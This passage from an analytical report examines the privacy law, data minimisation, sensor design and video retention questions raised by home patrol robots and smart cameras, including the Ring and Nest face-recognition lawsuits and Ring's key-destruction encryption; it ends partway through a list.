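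The Texas law applies to capturing a faceprint "for a commercial purpose". That probably covers a maker that sells face recognition as part of a subscription, but not an owner guarding a house. The cleaner cannot sue, because only the attorney general can enforce the law. The state can seek up to $25,000 per violation, and Meta agreed in 2024 to pay Texas $1.4 billion over face recognition.

Washington's 2017 law does little to protect a guest, because it excludes data generated from photographs and video and does not treat security as a commercial purpose. The 2023 law is much stronger, because it treats biometric data as health data and requires consent from the person the data describes. Its exception for requested services would not cover the weekend friend, who never requested face recognition. The cleaner is in a weaker position, since the law does not protect someone acting in an employment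 context.

### Explicit consent under Article 9 of the GDPR

Article 9 of both the EU and UK GDPR prohibits using biometric data to uniquely identify a person unless one of ten exceptions applies. Legitimate interests, the usual basis for a home camera, is not one of them. The only realistic exception for a patrol robot is explicit consent, which requires an express statement such as a signature or a ticked box.

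The EDPB's video guidelines give a very similar example, in which a hotel's cameras recognise VIPs and alert the manager when one arrives. The VIPs have all agreed to this, but the system is still unlawful unless every other guest it scans has also explicitly agreed. By the same reasoning, the residents' consent does not cover the friend. The EDPB does not apply Article 9 to a system that sorts people into categories without creating templates that identify them, so plain person detection should fall outside that article.

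A robot that labels a friend "unrecognised" may still be processing sensitive biometric data about them, even if its maker argues that the label does not identify them. The High Court rejected a similar argument in *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2019), a case about police cameras that compared passers-by with a watchlist. The police deleted unmatched faceprints almost immediately, but the court held that they had still processed sensitive biometric data about everyone they scanned, because they had to single out each face to compare it. The case applied the UK's rules for police, which define such data in much the same way.

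In the invented household, the owner probably does not need the friend's explicit consent, because the household exemption is likely to cover a friend's visit. The exemption probably does not cover the cleaner, so the owner would need consent that the cleaner could refuse without losing work. Few owners could prove that the cleaner was free to refuse, so it is safer to turn face comparison off on Tuesdays, when the cleaner comes.

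The household exemption does not cover the robot's maker. If the maker decides how to analyse and store faces, it needs the guest's explicit consent, even when the owner does not. The EU's AI Act has its own categories of biometric system, but they do not replace Article 9 of the GDPR. The question already arises in Britain, where Ring introduced face recognition on its fixed cameras in April 2026.

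### Sigwalt against Amazon

Ring began offering its Familiar Faces feature in the United States in December 2025. An owner who turns it on can name up to 50 people and get alerts such as "Chris at Front Door". On 1 June 2026 Charles Sigwalt, who lives in Virginia, sued Amazon and Ring over the feature in federal court in Seattle. No court has tested the allegations in the complaint, *Sigwalt v. Amazon.com, Inc* (2026).

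Sigwalt alleges that Ring's cameras scanned his face without his knowledge or consent while he was visiting friends and relatives. He says he never bought a Ring device or accepted Ring's terms, according to Recording Law's *Amazon Ring Sued Over "Familiar Faces" Facial Recognition (2026)* (2026). He wants to represent everyone in the United States whose face Familiar Faces has analysed, with a separate group for Virginians.

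Virginia has no equivalent of BIPA, so Sigwalt relies on more general laws. Biometric Update's *Amazon Ring sued over facial recognition feature* lists six claims: violations of Virginia's consumer protection, appropriation and computer crime statutes, intrusion upon seclusion, negligence and unjust enrichment. The appropriation statute, one of the weaker fits, prohibits using someone's name or picture for trade without written consent. It suits a company that puts a stranger's face in an advertisement better than one that measures the face and shows it only to the camera's owner.

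Amazon and Ring asked the court in September to dismiss the case. They argue that the plaintiffs have not shown that the feature processed their own faces. They also argue that the plaintiffs cannot use broader state laws to create biometric claims that lawmakers did not authorise (Kimery, 2026, *Amazon and Ring seek dismissal of Familiar Faces biometric privacy lawsuit*).

The first argument targets a real weakness in Sigwalt's complaint, which gives no address or date for any scan and does not name a friend who had turned the feature on. Other courts have recently insisted on such details. A California judge dismissed a suit over Google's Gemini assistant, with permission to amend it, because the plaintiffs gave too few specifics about the data Google had accessed, according to Law360's *Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now*. Wen, a litigator, similarly concludes from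 a ruling on an AI feature that alleging what a tool could do may not be enough without alleging what it did.

Sigwalt's best reply is that only Ring and the camera's owner can know whom the camera scanned. If plaintiffs had to prove a scan at the start of a case, companies would be best protected when they told bystanders the least. A visitor also cannot disable someone else's camera, whereas the plaintiffs in the ruling that Wen discusses could remove any future risk by disabling the feature. If Sigwalt can show that the camera scanned his face, he may not need to show further harm. In *Patel v. Facebook* (2019), the appeals court that covers Washington and California held that creating a face template without consent invades a person's private affairs and concrete interests.

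Amazon's second argument is probably the stronger one. Illinois lawmakers chose to let individuals sue over faceprints. Virginia's data protection act, which Sigwalt cites to support his consumer claim, requires consent for processing sensitive data, but only the attorney general can enforce it. A judge may therefore hesitate to let him bring the same complaint under another statute. That reasoning is less persuasive against a claim of intrusion upon seclusion, which courts developed long before any legislature considered faceprints.

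### The companies' other defences

Ring emphasises that the feature is off until an owner opts in. This gives owners a choice about their own privacy, but Senator Edward Markey, whom Sigwalt quotes, objected before the launch that the safeguard does not extend to the people on camera, who get no notice and no chance to refuse.

Google and Ring both pass much of the responsibility for consent to owners. Google tells owners that they may need visitors' consent, depending on where the owner lives. Ring recommends telling people before saving them as Familiar Faces and warns that some laws require explicit consent from visitors, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Face on File* (2026). An owner can reasonably ask a babysitter who comes every week, but can't ask an unfamiliar courier before the camera analyses the courier's face.

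The companies could go further and argue that the owner collects the data, since the owner switches the feature on, names the faces and receives the alerts. But a company that computes and stores the faceprints on its own servers would struggle to argue that somebody else collects them. SmarterArticles found that Ring's help page describes face profiles as "stored in the cloud, not on your Ring devices", although press coverage has suggested that the data stays on the device.

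Ring also relies on deletion, removing an unnamed profile after 30 days without another sighting and all face data after 180 days without recognition. The 30-day rule limits how long Ring keeps the profile of someone who passes a house once. It does much less for regular visitors, because each sighting restarts the 30 days. If the robot in the invented household followed Ring's rule, the friend's unnamed profile from the first weekend of March would be deleted in early April. The cleaner comes every seven days, so the cleaner's profile would not expire while the job lasted. If the owner named the cleaner to stop the Tuesday alerts, the data could remain for 180 days after the last visit instead of 30.

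Sigwalt disputes these periods because owners can cancel a subscription and later resume with their saved profiles. That does not prove much unless they resumed more than 180 days after cancelling, and he does not say how long they waited. He also quotes a warning from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that Amazon may keep an unsaved person's biometric data for up to six months. The 30-day rule and the six-month warning are hard to reconcile without Amazon's internal records.

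Someone who wants a profile deleted sooner has to ask each owner separately, according to Markey's office, which based this on Amazon's answers to the senator. A delivery driver with hundreds of stops can't realistically do that. A guest in a home has an easier time, because they know whom to ask and the owner can delete the profile in the app.

Ring does not offer Familiar Faces in Illinois, Texas, Quebec, or Portland, Oregon. For Sigwalt, this shows that the company can protect bystanders and chooses not to elsewhere. Amazon can answer that it obeys biometric laws where legislatures have passed them, which supports its argument that Virginia has no such law. Amazon has the stronger legal argument, but that does little for a guest in Virginia, who has the same privacy interest as a guest in Illinois.

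### The suits against Google

Google faces similar claims over Familiar Face Detection, a paid subscription feature on its Nest cameras and doorbells. Eight Virginia residents sued first, on 29 June 2026, in *Fennessy v. Google*. They allege that the camera scans everyone in view and that bystanders, unlike the owner, have no choice. They admit they cannot be certain which devices scanned them or when, and they blame this on how Google designed the system.

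*Trevino v. Google* followed on 1 July. Barbara Trevino, of Glendale, California, relies on intrusion upon seclusion and on the right to privacy in California's constitution, which also applies to private companies. That gives her a firmer basis than Sigwalt has in Virginia. The third suit, *Miller v. Google*, began on 17 July. *Google Nest Facial Recognition Lawsuits Over Familiar Faces* (Levine, 2026) reports the plaintiff's allegations that the feature scans children without any parent's consent and that Google does not disclose how long it keeps images of unfamiliar faces. She also alleges that Google knows the practice is legally sensitive, because it disables the feature in Illinois. Google calls this a precaution in response to state legislation.

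On 4 September Judge Edward J. Davila combined the three cases as *In re Nest Privacy Litigation*. The plaintiffs had until 19 October to file a joint complaint, and Google's response was due on 1 December. News reports up to early December 2026 mention no settlement or ruling on the merits in either the Google or the Amazon litigation.

### What the outcomes would mean indoors

If Amazon wins only because Sigwalt cannot show that a camera scanned him, the ruling would do little to weaken the claims of guests in a household with a robot, who could have evidence that a passer-by rarely has. A friend who stayed for the weekend knows the address, the dates and the robot. The owner could open the app and find the friend's unnamed profile, or a log entry for an unrecognised person in the spare room.

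A ruling that only biometric statutes can support such claims would do more damage. In states without such a statute, the friend would have no special protection against a maker that analysed and stored the friend's face. The friend could still sue the owner for filming in the bedroom, but that claim would be about the video, and the faceprint would add little.

If the intrusion claims survive, they should be stronger for a robot than for a doorbell. Sigwalt's complaint focuses on cameras at the entrance and describes the homes of friends and relatives as "public places", an odd phrase in a claim about seclusion. Guests expect the household to look at them on the doorstep, but not in the spare room. A court that found face scanning offensive on the doorstep could hardly excuse it beside a bed, and a court that excused it on the doorstep could still decide differently indoors.

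If the plaintiffs' claims survive a motion to dismiss, the plaintiffs could demand internal documents about what happens to unmatched faces, which would help resolve the disagreement over 30 days and six months. Surviving the motion would not establish that the companies broke the law. A later settlement could change Ring's and Google's products but would not bind any other robot maker.

A maker that lost would have trouble collecting consent from every guest, because the robot has to scan them to know who they are. It could more easily erase unmatched faceprints immediately, or turn comparison off whenever the owner reports a visitor. A robot that detects people without identifying them would be unaffected. Ring's Drone Cam may work this way, but Ring added Familiar Faces to doorbells that customers already owned. It could add the feature to a robot too, and a guest who had stayed in the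 house before would have no way to notice.

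## How much recording does intruder detection need?

To tell an owner that someone has broken in, a robot has to look into a room and decide whether a person is there, but it does not have to keep the pictures. Stored video is useful later, mainly for showing the police who the burglar was, but on nearly every patrol there is no burglar. Under the principle of data minimisation, the owner needs a good enough reason to keep the video from those patrols.

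### Purpose, suitability and less intrusive means

Article 5(1)(c) of the GDPR requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for its purpose. A controller therefore has to name a purpose, show that the data helps to achieve it, and choose a less intrusive means if one would work about as well. Article 25 requires the controller to design the system to meet these requirements. With its default settings, the system should process only the data that each purpose needs, which limits how much it collects, how long it keeps the data and who can open it.

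The household exemption may free the owner from these duties towards the friend, though probably not towards the cleaner. The test is still a sensible way to judge the robot's settings.

"Home security" is too broad a purpose to test recording against, because it covers tasks that need different data. Detecting an intruder requires a yes or no and the name of a room. Identifying the intruder requires a sharp picture of that person only. Checking for a leak or a pan left on the cooker requires a current view of the floor or the hob, and normally no stored video. Checking when the cleaner arrived is a separate purpose, which an owner cannot justify by having bought the robot to look for burglars.

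Improving the maker's software is also a separate purpose from detecting intruders, since an extra hour of kitchen video might improve the software without making the house any safer from burglars. In *Beyond Tasks*, Menik and Jayalath (2026) imagine companion robots that learn continuously in the home and use idle periods to collect data. They also ask what such a robot should collect, when, and how long it should keep the data.

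### Four recording policies

The invented household records all six of its eight-minute patrols. The table compares that policy with three others, at retention periods of 72 hours and 180 days. The household keeps its footage for 180 days, and the EDPB expects more justification for storage beyond 72 hours. The figures for continuous recording are for one fixed camera, because a drone that flies for eight minutes cannot film all day.

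| Policy | Assumption | Video held at 180 days | Video held at 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous recording | One fixed camera, 24 hours a day | 4,320 hours | 72 hours |
| Every patrol | 48 minutes a day | 144 hours | 2.4 hours |
| Only when the robot detects a person | Four patrols a day find someone, for two minutes each | 24 hours | 24 minutes |
| Only after a door or window alarm | One needless alarm every 30 days, one flight each | 48 minutes | Usually nothing |

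A robot that records only when it detects a person discards five-sixths of the patrol video. This saves storage but protects almost nobody's privacy, because the discarded video shows empty rooms and the robot keeps every second in which the friend, the cleaner or the child appears. It works as a privacy measure only when the house should be empty.

Under the alarm-only policy, the household would store as much video in six months as it now stores in a day. Some of that video would show the cleaner, who set off the alarm by mistake, but the owner could delete the clip the same afternoon. McNeal reports that the Drone Cam can already fly to the site of an incident that triggers it, so the policy needs no new hardware.

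The total hours of video are a poor guide to what an archive reveals. A continuous camera in the hall stores 4,320 hours, 30 times as much as the robot, but nearly all of it shows the same empty hall. None of it shows a bed, so it could not establish how often the couple sleep apart. If the robot divides its time evenly among six rooms, it stores 24 hours of video of each room, in 1,080 visits of 80 seconds. Someone could then find out how often the couple sleep apart by glancing at the spare-room clip from each day's last patrol. There are 180 of these clips, four hours in all.

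Regular video clips are enough to show a person's habits, even without continuous recording. If a robot records one clip a night and deletes each after 72 hours, it holds only three clips at a time, which show very little about a habit.

### Burglaries and false alarms

Burglary is rare enough that even an accurate robot will mostly raise false alarms. *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) reports a US survey estimate of 12.0 burglaries or trespasses per 1,000 households in 2024. At that rate, an average household would expect one about every 83 years. The figure overstates how often an indoor robot would have an intruder to detect, because it includes failed attempts and break-ins at garages and sheds. The rate was 8.2 per 1,000 for incidents in which the offender stole or tried to steal something.

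The risk has probably fallen since. FBI figures show that burglary fell 15.8% in 2025, according to Kiowa County Press' *Violent crime in US fell at record pace in 2025*. For England and Wales, the Office for National Statistics estimated 327,000 domestic burglaries in the year to December 2025, 22% fewer than a year earlier. With roughly 25 million households, that is about 13 burglaries per 1,000 households, so the calculation gives much the same result there.

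Six patrols a day make 2,190 a year. If 1% of them wrongly report an intruder, perhaps because the software mistakes a coat on a chair for a person, the owner gets about 22 false alarms a year, or 1,825 for every expected burglary. The robot could make only one mistake in 182,500 patrols if false alarms were to be no more common than burglaries. The cleaner adds another 52 alerts a year if one patrol falls within each weekly visit. These alerts correctly report an unrecognised person, but not a burglar.

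Scheduled patrols would also miss most burglaries. Suppose a burglar stays for ten minutes and is equally likely to come at any time of day. An eight-minute patrol overlaps with the burglary if the burglar arrives during the patrol or in the ten minutes before it, a total of 18 minutes. Six patrols a day would cover 108 of the 1,440 minutes, or 7.5%. Fitting all six into the eight hours when the house is empty and a burglary is most likely would improve the odds, but even if every burglary happened in those hours, the patrols would miss more than three-quarters of them.

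A flight triggered by a door sensor does not depend on this luck. The next table is based on an assumed 12 needless alarms a year, all from faulty sensors or doors that blew open, and the same 1% error rate once the robot is in the air.

| | Six scheduled patrols a day | Flights only after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Flights a year | 2,190 | 12 |
| False reports of an intruder a year | 21.9 | 0.12 |
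| Expected burglaries a year | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| False reports per expected burglary | 1,825 | 10 |
| Share of burglaries under way during a flight | 7.5% | Up to 100%, if the burglar trips a sensor |

The improvement comes from requiring two unlikely mistakes in a row, one by the sensor and one by the robot. The 1% rate and the number of needless alarms are guesses, but they would have to be very wrong to reverse the comparison. The best case for a patrol robot is checking alarms, because the owner would otherwise have to drive home or ask the police to go. The scheduled patrols account for nearly all the recording in this household and contribute very little to finding burglars. They therefore fail the suitability test as a means of intruder detection, before anyone weighs the friend's privacy.

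Some owners want scheduled patrols to look for leaks or other hazards. That is a reasonable purpose, but the robot can show the owner a live view of the boiler and store nothing.

### Do cameras deter burglars or help to catch them?

Most research on cameras and crime concerns public places. *CCTV Surveillance for Crime Prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2019) combined evaluations from four decades and found about 13% less crime where cameras were installed than in comparison areas. The effect was largest and most consistent in car parks, though there were also reductions in residential areas. Offenders can see those cameras before they decide what to do, but a burglar usually learns of an indoor drone only after breaking in. A window sticker could deter the burglar earlier without recording anyone.

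Research on household security offers stronger evidence for simpler devices. *The Effectiveness of Burglary Security Devices* (Tseloni, Thompson and colleagues, 2017) used the Crime Survey for England and Wales to compare how well devices protected homes. Among single devices, outdoor lights and double locks or deadlocks on doors did best. Money Digest's *Why The Burglary Rate In America Might Surprise You* cites a 2021 study in the *Security Journal* that attributes much of an 80% fall in US burglary over 40 years to security technology. The article lists alarms, motion-activated lights and smart locks, but not cameras. Smart locks are too recent to explain much of a 40-year decline, so the list is only rough support for the value of simpler devices.

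The case for video as evidence is stronger. Ashby (2017), in *The Value of CCTV Surveillance Cameras as an Investigative Tool*, examined 251,195 crimes on Britain's railways. Investigators had footage for 45% of the crimes and useful footage for 29%, and they were more likely to solve most types of crime when they had useful footage. The benefit may be smaller in homes, because railways have far more cameras and staff who know how to retrieve the footage. The police also need someone to give them the footage, but victims or others reported only 41% of burglaries in the United States to the police in 2024, according to Tapp and Coen.

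At most, this evidence justifies keeping a clear recording of a break-in, not the video from other patrols. The March video of the friend, for example, does not show the burglar whom the robot filmed in August. An owner could fairly argue that old footage from an outdoor camera might show someone inspecting the house before a break-in, but this argument is weaker for a robot that films bedrooms, because few burglars enter them beforehand.

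### Limiting when and where the robot films

The simplest technical limit is to let the robot fly only when everyone is away. If the house is empty for two of the six daily patrols, the archive shrinks from 144 hours to 48 and contains almost no footage of people. The robot won't detect a burglar who comes while the family is asleep, but door and window sensors still can, and people at home can respond to an alarm themselves.

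Away-only operation depends on how the system decides that the house is empty. A robot that checks whether the residents' phones have left would film a cleaner who is there while they are out. An alarm that someone sets by hand is more reliable, provided that the owner remembers to leave it off when the cleaner is due, and it needs no record of the household's routines. Ring (2026) has announced alerts that adapt to those routines. These could spare the owner some needless alerts, but the system has to learn when people come and go, so it may need a record that data minimisation is supposed to avoid.

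No-go zones keep the robot out of chosen rooms. Drone Cam owners can do something similar by choosing the patrol route. A robot that stays out of the bedrooms cannot find a burglar hiding in one, but it can detect most burglars from the downstairs hall and the landing, because anyone moving between floors has to pass there. The camera has to face away from open doors, or it can still record inside the rooms the robot cannot enter.

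Research on another kind of home robot suggests that, for many tasks, a robot needs to notice what happens in only a few places. In *Designing Robots for Families*, Xu, Michaelis and colleagues (2026) worked with ten families to plan reminders, such as telling a child to stop watching television. They then put a wheeled robot in eight of the homes for four days. For most families, a handful of locations covered everything the robot had to notice. After the planning sessions, the researchers added a privacy mode button to the robot's screen.

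The same robot shows how on-device processing can go wrong. It drove to a preset place and took a snapshot, and a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, cheap computer in the home, checked the snapshot for people and objects. If the result was relevant to a reminder, the computer sent the snapshot to a large AI model in the cloud to work out what the people were doing. This filter kept many pictures of empty rooms at home and sent out the pictures of children. That made sense for homework reminders, but a patrol robot with the same filter would send pictures of a visiting friend to the cloud.

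The small computer could do more of the processing for intruder detection, because it only has to determine whether anyone is there. The robot could do this on board and send out nothing unless the alarm was on. Coarse sensors need very little energy for this. *PepDeTech* (2026), which presents a battery-powered occupancy sensor that processes its data on a chip, cites an earlier system that used 17 to 120 millionths of a joule to analyse each infrared picture. At the higher figure, a million analyses would take about as much energy as a 10-watt bulb uses in 12 seconds. Steering a drone around household objects is a harder computing problem, and Ring's drone uses cloud processing for it.

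On-device processing protects people from the company and from anyone who breaks into its servers, but the owner can still watch the friend's clip.

### Depth, heat and coarse pictures

A robot can also carry a sensor that never captures a recognisable face. A depth sensor measures the distance to each point in view, so it shows a person's shape but not skin, clothing colours or the writing on a letter. A thermal array measures heat, so a person appears as a warm patch. Radar detects people from reflected radio waves. *PepDeTech* collects results from earlier systems of these kinds.

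| Sensor | Task | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal array of 8×8 points, with a motion sensor | Estimating how many people are present | Typical error of 0.35 persons |
| Thermal array | Detecting people who pass through a doorway | 93% accuracy |
| Kinect depth camera | Detecting people in single frames | Over 99% accuracy |
| Depth sensors of 8×8 points | Counting people who cross between zones | About 0.4% error |
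| Radar | Tracking people | 98% accuracy for one person, 65% for five |

Radar's poor result with five people hardly matters here, since an alarm in an empty house only has to detect one person. *PepDeTech* points out that errors in counting systems can accumulate. If such a system misses one exit, it may count somebody as still in the kitchen for hours. At 99% accuracy per frame, a robot that checked one frame a second could be wrong in about five of the 480 frames in a patrol, so it would have to detect a person in several consecutive frames before raising an alarm.

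These systems mostly watched a fixed doorway or zone, and a flying robot would probably do worse because the whole scene shifts as it moves. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues warn that vision models trained on public image collections often fail in real homes without extensive adaptation, because layouts differ and people move furniture. They describe thermal cameras and radar as useful complements when ordinary vision is impaired, not as replacements for the camera.

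*TaFall* (2026) uses a $10 thermal array with 80×62 points that works in complete darkness and shows a person's rough posture. Six of them, one for each room, would cost $60 in parts, and the robot could stay in its dock until one of them detected somebody. But fixed sensors would record which rooms were occupied all day, whereas the robot checks only six times. They would reduce the recording only if they were on when the alarm was on and off otherwise. Thermal data can also reveal a lot about people. *TaFall* uses it to detect falls, and a sensor that can follow someone losing their balance could probably also show that two people are in a bed.

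Another approach is an ordinary colour camera with very few pixels. In *Designing Privacy-Preserving Visual Perception for Robot Navigation Based on User Privacy Preferences*, Huang, Pan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 62 people online about how coarse a robot's pictures should be. Of these, 66% would not let a robot clearly scan everything in their private spaces. Most respondents accepted pictures of a face or an identity card at 32×32 pixels or below, but preferred 16×16 or below.

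In a second survey, 149 people judged pictures that a real robot took on ten drives towards things such as a face, a passport or a private chat on a screen. They saw each scene at four resolutions and three distances. People wanted coarser pictures as the robot came closer. At more than three metres, the most common threshold for a picture without private information was 32×32 pixels. At about a metre it was 16×16, and at less than half a metre many chose 8×8.

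Huang and colleagues then put the same questions to an AI model. At 32×32 pixels, it reported private information in half of the distant pictures and 90% of the closest ones, and judged the information recognisable in 60% of the closest. The model could still make out rough shapes that people no longer noticed. These percentages are imprecise because they come from only ten drives, and a "yes" from the model doesn't show that it could read the passport. Even so, software may be able to detect private information in a picture that looks safely blurred to the friend.

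Huang and colleagues propose that a robot lower its resolution as it approaches something private. A security robot needs higher resolution as it approaches a burglar, which is another reason to treat detecting intruders and collecting evidence as separate tasks.

Very coarse pictures also make detection harder. The Drone Cam's lens covers 148 degrees. If 16 pixels were spread evenly across that view, each would cover about nine degrees. A person three metres away would be roughly one pixel wide, and their face a third of a pixel. This would protect privacy well, but the robot could hardly tell an intruder from a piece of furniture. A narrower lens would help, but the robot would have to turn more often to see the whole room.

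Researchers have tried to recover some of the lost detail. *Privacy-Preserving Semantic Segmentation from Ultra-Low-Resolution RGB Inputs* (2025) trains software to label objects in 16×16-pixel colour pictures well enough for a robot to find its way to a target. *Privacy-Preserving Semantic Segmentation from High-Resolution Depth and Ultra-Low-Resolution RGB* (2026) adds a detailed depth picture, because coarse colour alone loses too much of the layout. This combination seems the most promising for a patrol robot that must both navigate and detect people. But detailed depth also captures body shape and posture, and Huang and colleagues caution that the privacy benefits of depth sensing may shrink as sensors improve.

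None of these sensors makes people anonymous in a house with so few occupants. A warm patch in the spare room on the first weekend of March is identifiable as the friend at any resolution. But nobody can see the friend's face, nightclothes or book, which were most of what made the clip objectionable.

### Blurring and shutters

Blurring starts with a full picture and hides part of it. The software can blur only the faces it finds, so any it misses stay sharp. The unblurred picture also exists for at least a moment in the robot's memory or on a server, where a hacker could take it. In the first survey by Huang and colleagues, people preferred a camera that captures less to one that captures everything and blurs it afterwards.

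Blurring can also fail against facial recognition software. In *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning*, McPherson, Shokri and Shmatikov (2016) trained neural networks to recognise people in blurred and pixelated photographs. Their method picks from a known list of people, and a household's list is very short. Blurring is still useful for clips that the owner shares, such as a video of a break-in with a child in the background. It doesn't affect detection if the robot blurs the video after checking it for intruders, but blurring every face would also hide the burglar's.

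A physical shutter is the only one of these measures that a guest can check without trusting the owner, the app or the maker. Ring already sells a fixed indoor camera whose lens the owner can cover, and the Rover's mast retracts in Sleep Mode. The Drone Cam's camera is off in its dock, but a guest cannot confirm this by looking.

On a patrol robot, the shutter could cover the colour camera during flight as well. The robot would navigate and look for people with a depth or thermal sensor, and open the shutter only if the alarm was on and it had found somebody. The camera would then record a burglar in full colour, but it would miss the second or two that the shutter takes to open, and any burglar the coarser sensor failed to detect. If the friend in the spare room heard the drone and looked up, they would see that the lens was covered.

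## How long may the video history be kept, and who can decrypt it?

The retention period determines how long a robot's saved clips stay in the owner's account, and the encryption determines who can watch them during that time. In August 2026 Ring announced that it would start destroying its own keys to customers' videos after 24 hours. The owner has separate keys and can keep watching for as long as the archive lasts, which may be 180 days. A guest who hears about Ring's announcement might wrongly think the videos are deleted after a day.

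### What the services offer

Most camera companies store video online only for subscribers. But Google's Nest cameras also upload short clips for non-subscribers, who can view them for a few hours, according to *Why ‘deleted’ doesn’t mean gone* (Tuohy, 2026). Paid plans keep highlights for 30 to 60 days, as Michigan Public's *How the FBI might have gotten inaccessible camera footage* (2026) reports.

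| Service | Usual period | Longest period |
|---|---|---|
| Google Nest, no subscription | 3 hours on older models, 6 hours on the latest | The same |
| Google Nest, with a subscription | 30 or 60 days, depending on the plan | 60 days |
| Ring, with a subscription | 60 days in the United States, 30 in the UK and EU | 180 days |
| Apple's HomeKit Secure Video | 10 days | 10 days |

The owner in the invented household uses the longest period that Ring and Astro offer. On Ring's usual American setting, the video of the friend from the first weekend of March would be deleted in early May, and on the European setting in early April. Apple's service would delete it by mid-March. These products do much the same job, so the differences probably depend more on what sells subscriptions than on how long anyone needs the video to deal with a burglary.

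### Storage limits in Europe, the UK and the United States

Article 5(1)(e) of the GDPR, the storage limitation principle, forbids keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than its purpose requires, but sets no number of days. The EDPB's video guidelines advise controllers to erase footage after a few days in most cases and to have stronger reasons for keeping it beyond 72 hours. In their example, the owner of a small shop would normally notice vandalism the same day, so 24 hours of storage is enough, though a weekend or holiday closure may justify more.

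The ICO sets no fixed period either. It advises householders who fall outside the exemption to delete recordings regularly, and automatically if they can. It also tells organisations not to let a system's storage capacity decide how long they keep video. A householder who picks 180 days because the app allows it also makes the mistake of letting the system set the period.

The EDPB's shop example adapts easily to a house. People usually discover a burglary when they come home, so the owner needs the video until someone has returned and looked round, plus a few days to save the relevant clip. In an ordinary week, 72 hours is enough. Before a two-week holiday, the owner could raise the period to 17 days and lower it afterwards. Once the owner has saved a clip of a break-in, they don't need to keep the rest of the archive with it.

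Keeping video for months is unlikely to help with thefts that come to light late, as when someone opens a jewellery box in June and finds it empty, because a robot that spends 80 seconds in a bedroom probably didn't film the theft. The archive would show who had been in the house since Christmas, mainly the cleaner and the friend, so the owner would be keeping video to check on guests rather than to detect intruders.

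The cleaner can probably rely on these limits, at least in the UK, but the household exemption probably prevents the friend from doing so. If the app has only one retention setting for the robot, an owner who shortens it for the cleaner also shortens it for the friend.

The United States has no general limit on how long a householder may keep video. State biometric laws set deadlines for deleting faceprints, and some state privacy laws limit how long businesses keep personal data, but neither kind of law requires an owner in Virginia to delete a clip of a weekend guest. Jaron Mink, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told NPR that American companies often decide for themselves how long to keep data, and that deleting it can be hard if the system wasn't designed for deletion.

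### The Guthrie footage

A case in Arizona showed that video can outlast the period a company advertises. According to the authorities, someone abducted Nancy Guthrie, the mother of the television presenter Savannah Guthrie, from her home in Tucson early on 1 February 2026. She had a Google Nest doorbell but no subscription. Sheriff Chris Nanos said that the camera disconnected shortly before 2 a.m. and that its software later detected motion, but that no video survived because, without a subscription, the system had overwritten it.

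On 10 February the FBI released video of an armed, masked person at Guthrie's door. FBI director Kash Patel said investigators had recovered it from "residual data located in backend systems". *Law enforcement thought Nancy Guthrie’s smart camera was disconnected* (Riddle and Liedtke, 2026) reports that Google did not immediately answer questions about how it had captured or extracted the footage. The company confirmed to Tuohy only that it was "assisting law enforcement with their investigations".

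Video left the house even though Guthrie had no subscription. Tuohy infers that she had an older doorbell, which uploads clips of up to five minutes and makes them available for three hours. Those three hours had passed by the time she was reported missing later that morning. The app would no longer have shown any clips, but some of the video was still on Google's systems days later.

How the video survived is less certain. Gold and Stelter's *How Google played a key role in recovering the video* cites a person familiar with the investigation, who said that Google's engineers needed several days and that investigators had not known whether they would succeed. Nick Barreiro, a forensic analyst with no direct knowledge of Google's systems, told Tuohy that deleting a file normally marks its space as free, and that the contents remain until new data replaces them. In July, Patel gave a slightly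 different account, saying that the video was in a cache, a temporary store, and close to deletion, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Nancy Guthrie video may have been erased*.

Barreiro describes data that happened to survive deletion, while Patel describes data that was still due to be deleted. In either case, the customer could see the clip for three hours, but Google's systems held it for longer.

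Patel also said that more footage might have survived if the sheriff had called in the FBI sooner. That is plausible, since each day of delay gave the system more time to overwrite data. But Patel was criticising the sheriff's handling of the case, and nobody can now check what was lost. Barreiro thought that Google would not make such an effort in a typical case, so this one does not show that companies can routinely recover deleted video.

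Ring told Tuohy that it was not familiar with the concept of "residual data" and that deleted footage was gone when customers asked for it. That is reassuring about ordinary requests, but it is weaker evidence of what Ring's engineers could find if they spent a few days searching on the FBI's behalf, as Google's engineers did.

According to a passage from Google's privacy policy that Riddle and Liedtke quote, a camera can record while offline, so people may see no visual indicator when it later sends the video to Google. A guest who sees that the recording light is off therefore can't assume that the camera has no video left to upload.

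### What deletion leaves behind

When an owner deletes a clip from a robot's video history, several things derived from it may remain.

| What may remain | Why deleting the clip may not remove it |
|---|---|
| Backups, caches and space awaiting overwriting | The service can hide a clip from the owner before it erases every copy |
| Faceprints | The maker stores them separately, under their own deletion rules |
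| Text descriptions and alerts | Software creates them from the video as new records |
| The floor plan | The robot needs it for the next patrol |
| Shared and downloaded copies | They are on other people's phones or other companies' servers |
| Trained models | Deleting a training video does not undo its effect on the model |

Text descriptions are the newest item. Ring's Smart Video Descriptions feature generates a sentence about a clip, which for the friend's clip might be "A person is reading in bed." The sentence takes up almost no space, and an owner can search hundreds like it in a second. It contains less detail than the video but still records that the friend was in bed in that room on that night. A company that promises to delete video should therefore also say when it deletes the descriptions.

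A clip is hardest to remove from a trained model, because training adjusts millions or billions of numbers a little at a time, and no single group of them corresponds to one clip. The surest remedy is to train the model again without the clip. Regulators can require something similar. Ring's 2023 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, required the company to delete models and algorithms derived from videos that its staff had unlawfully reviewed. The EDPB said in a 2024 opinion that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. Few guests could prove that their own clip was in the training data, so in practice this protection depends on regulators.

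If a company stores only encrypted video, destroying every copy of the key makes all leftover backups and fragments unreadable at once, wherever they are. Ring's new system uses this idea to remove the company's own access, but not the owner's.

### How Ring destroys its keys

According to Gizmodo, Ring's earlier default encrypted video on its way to the cloud, but Ring's cloud services could still access the stored video. Ring's white paper *Throw Away the Key Encryption*, dated 26 August 2026, describes the replacement, called TAKE. On a camera that can encrypt video itself, TAKE works as follows.

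1. The owner's app creates an encryption group for the camera. The members are the camera, the owner's devices and a "cloud member" that represents Ring's servers. Only the owner's apps or browsers can add or remove the cloud member.
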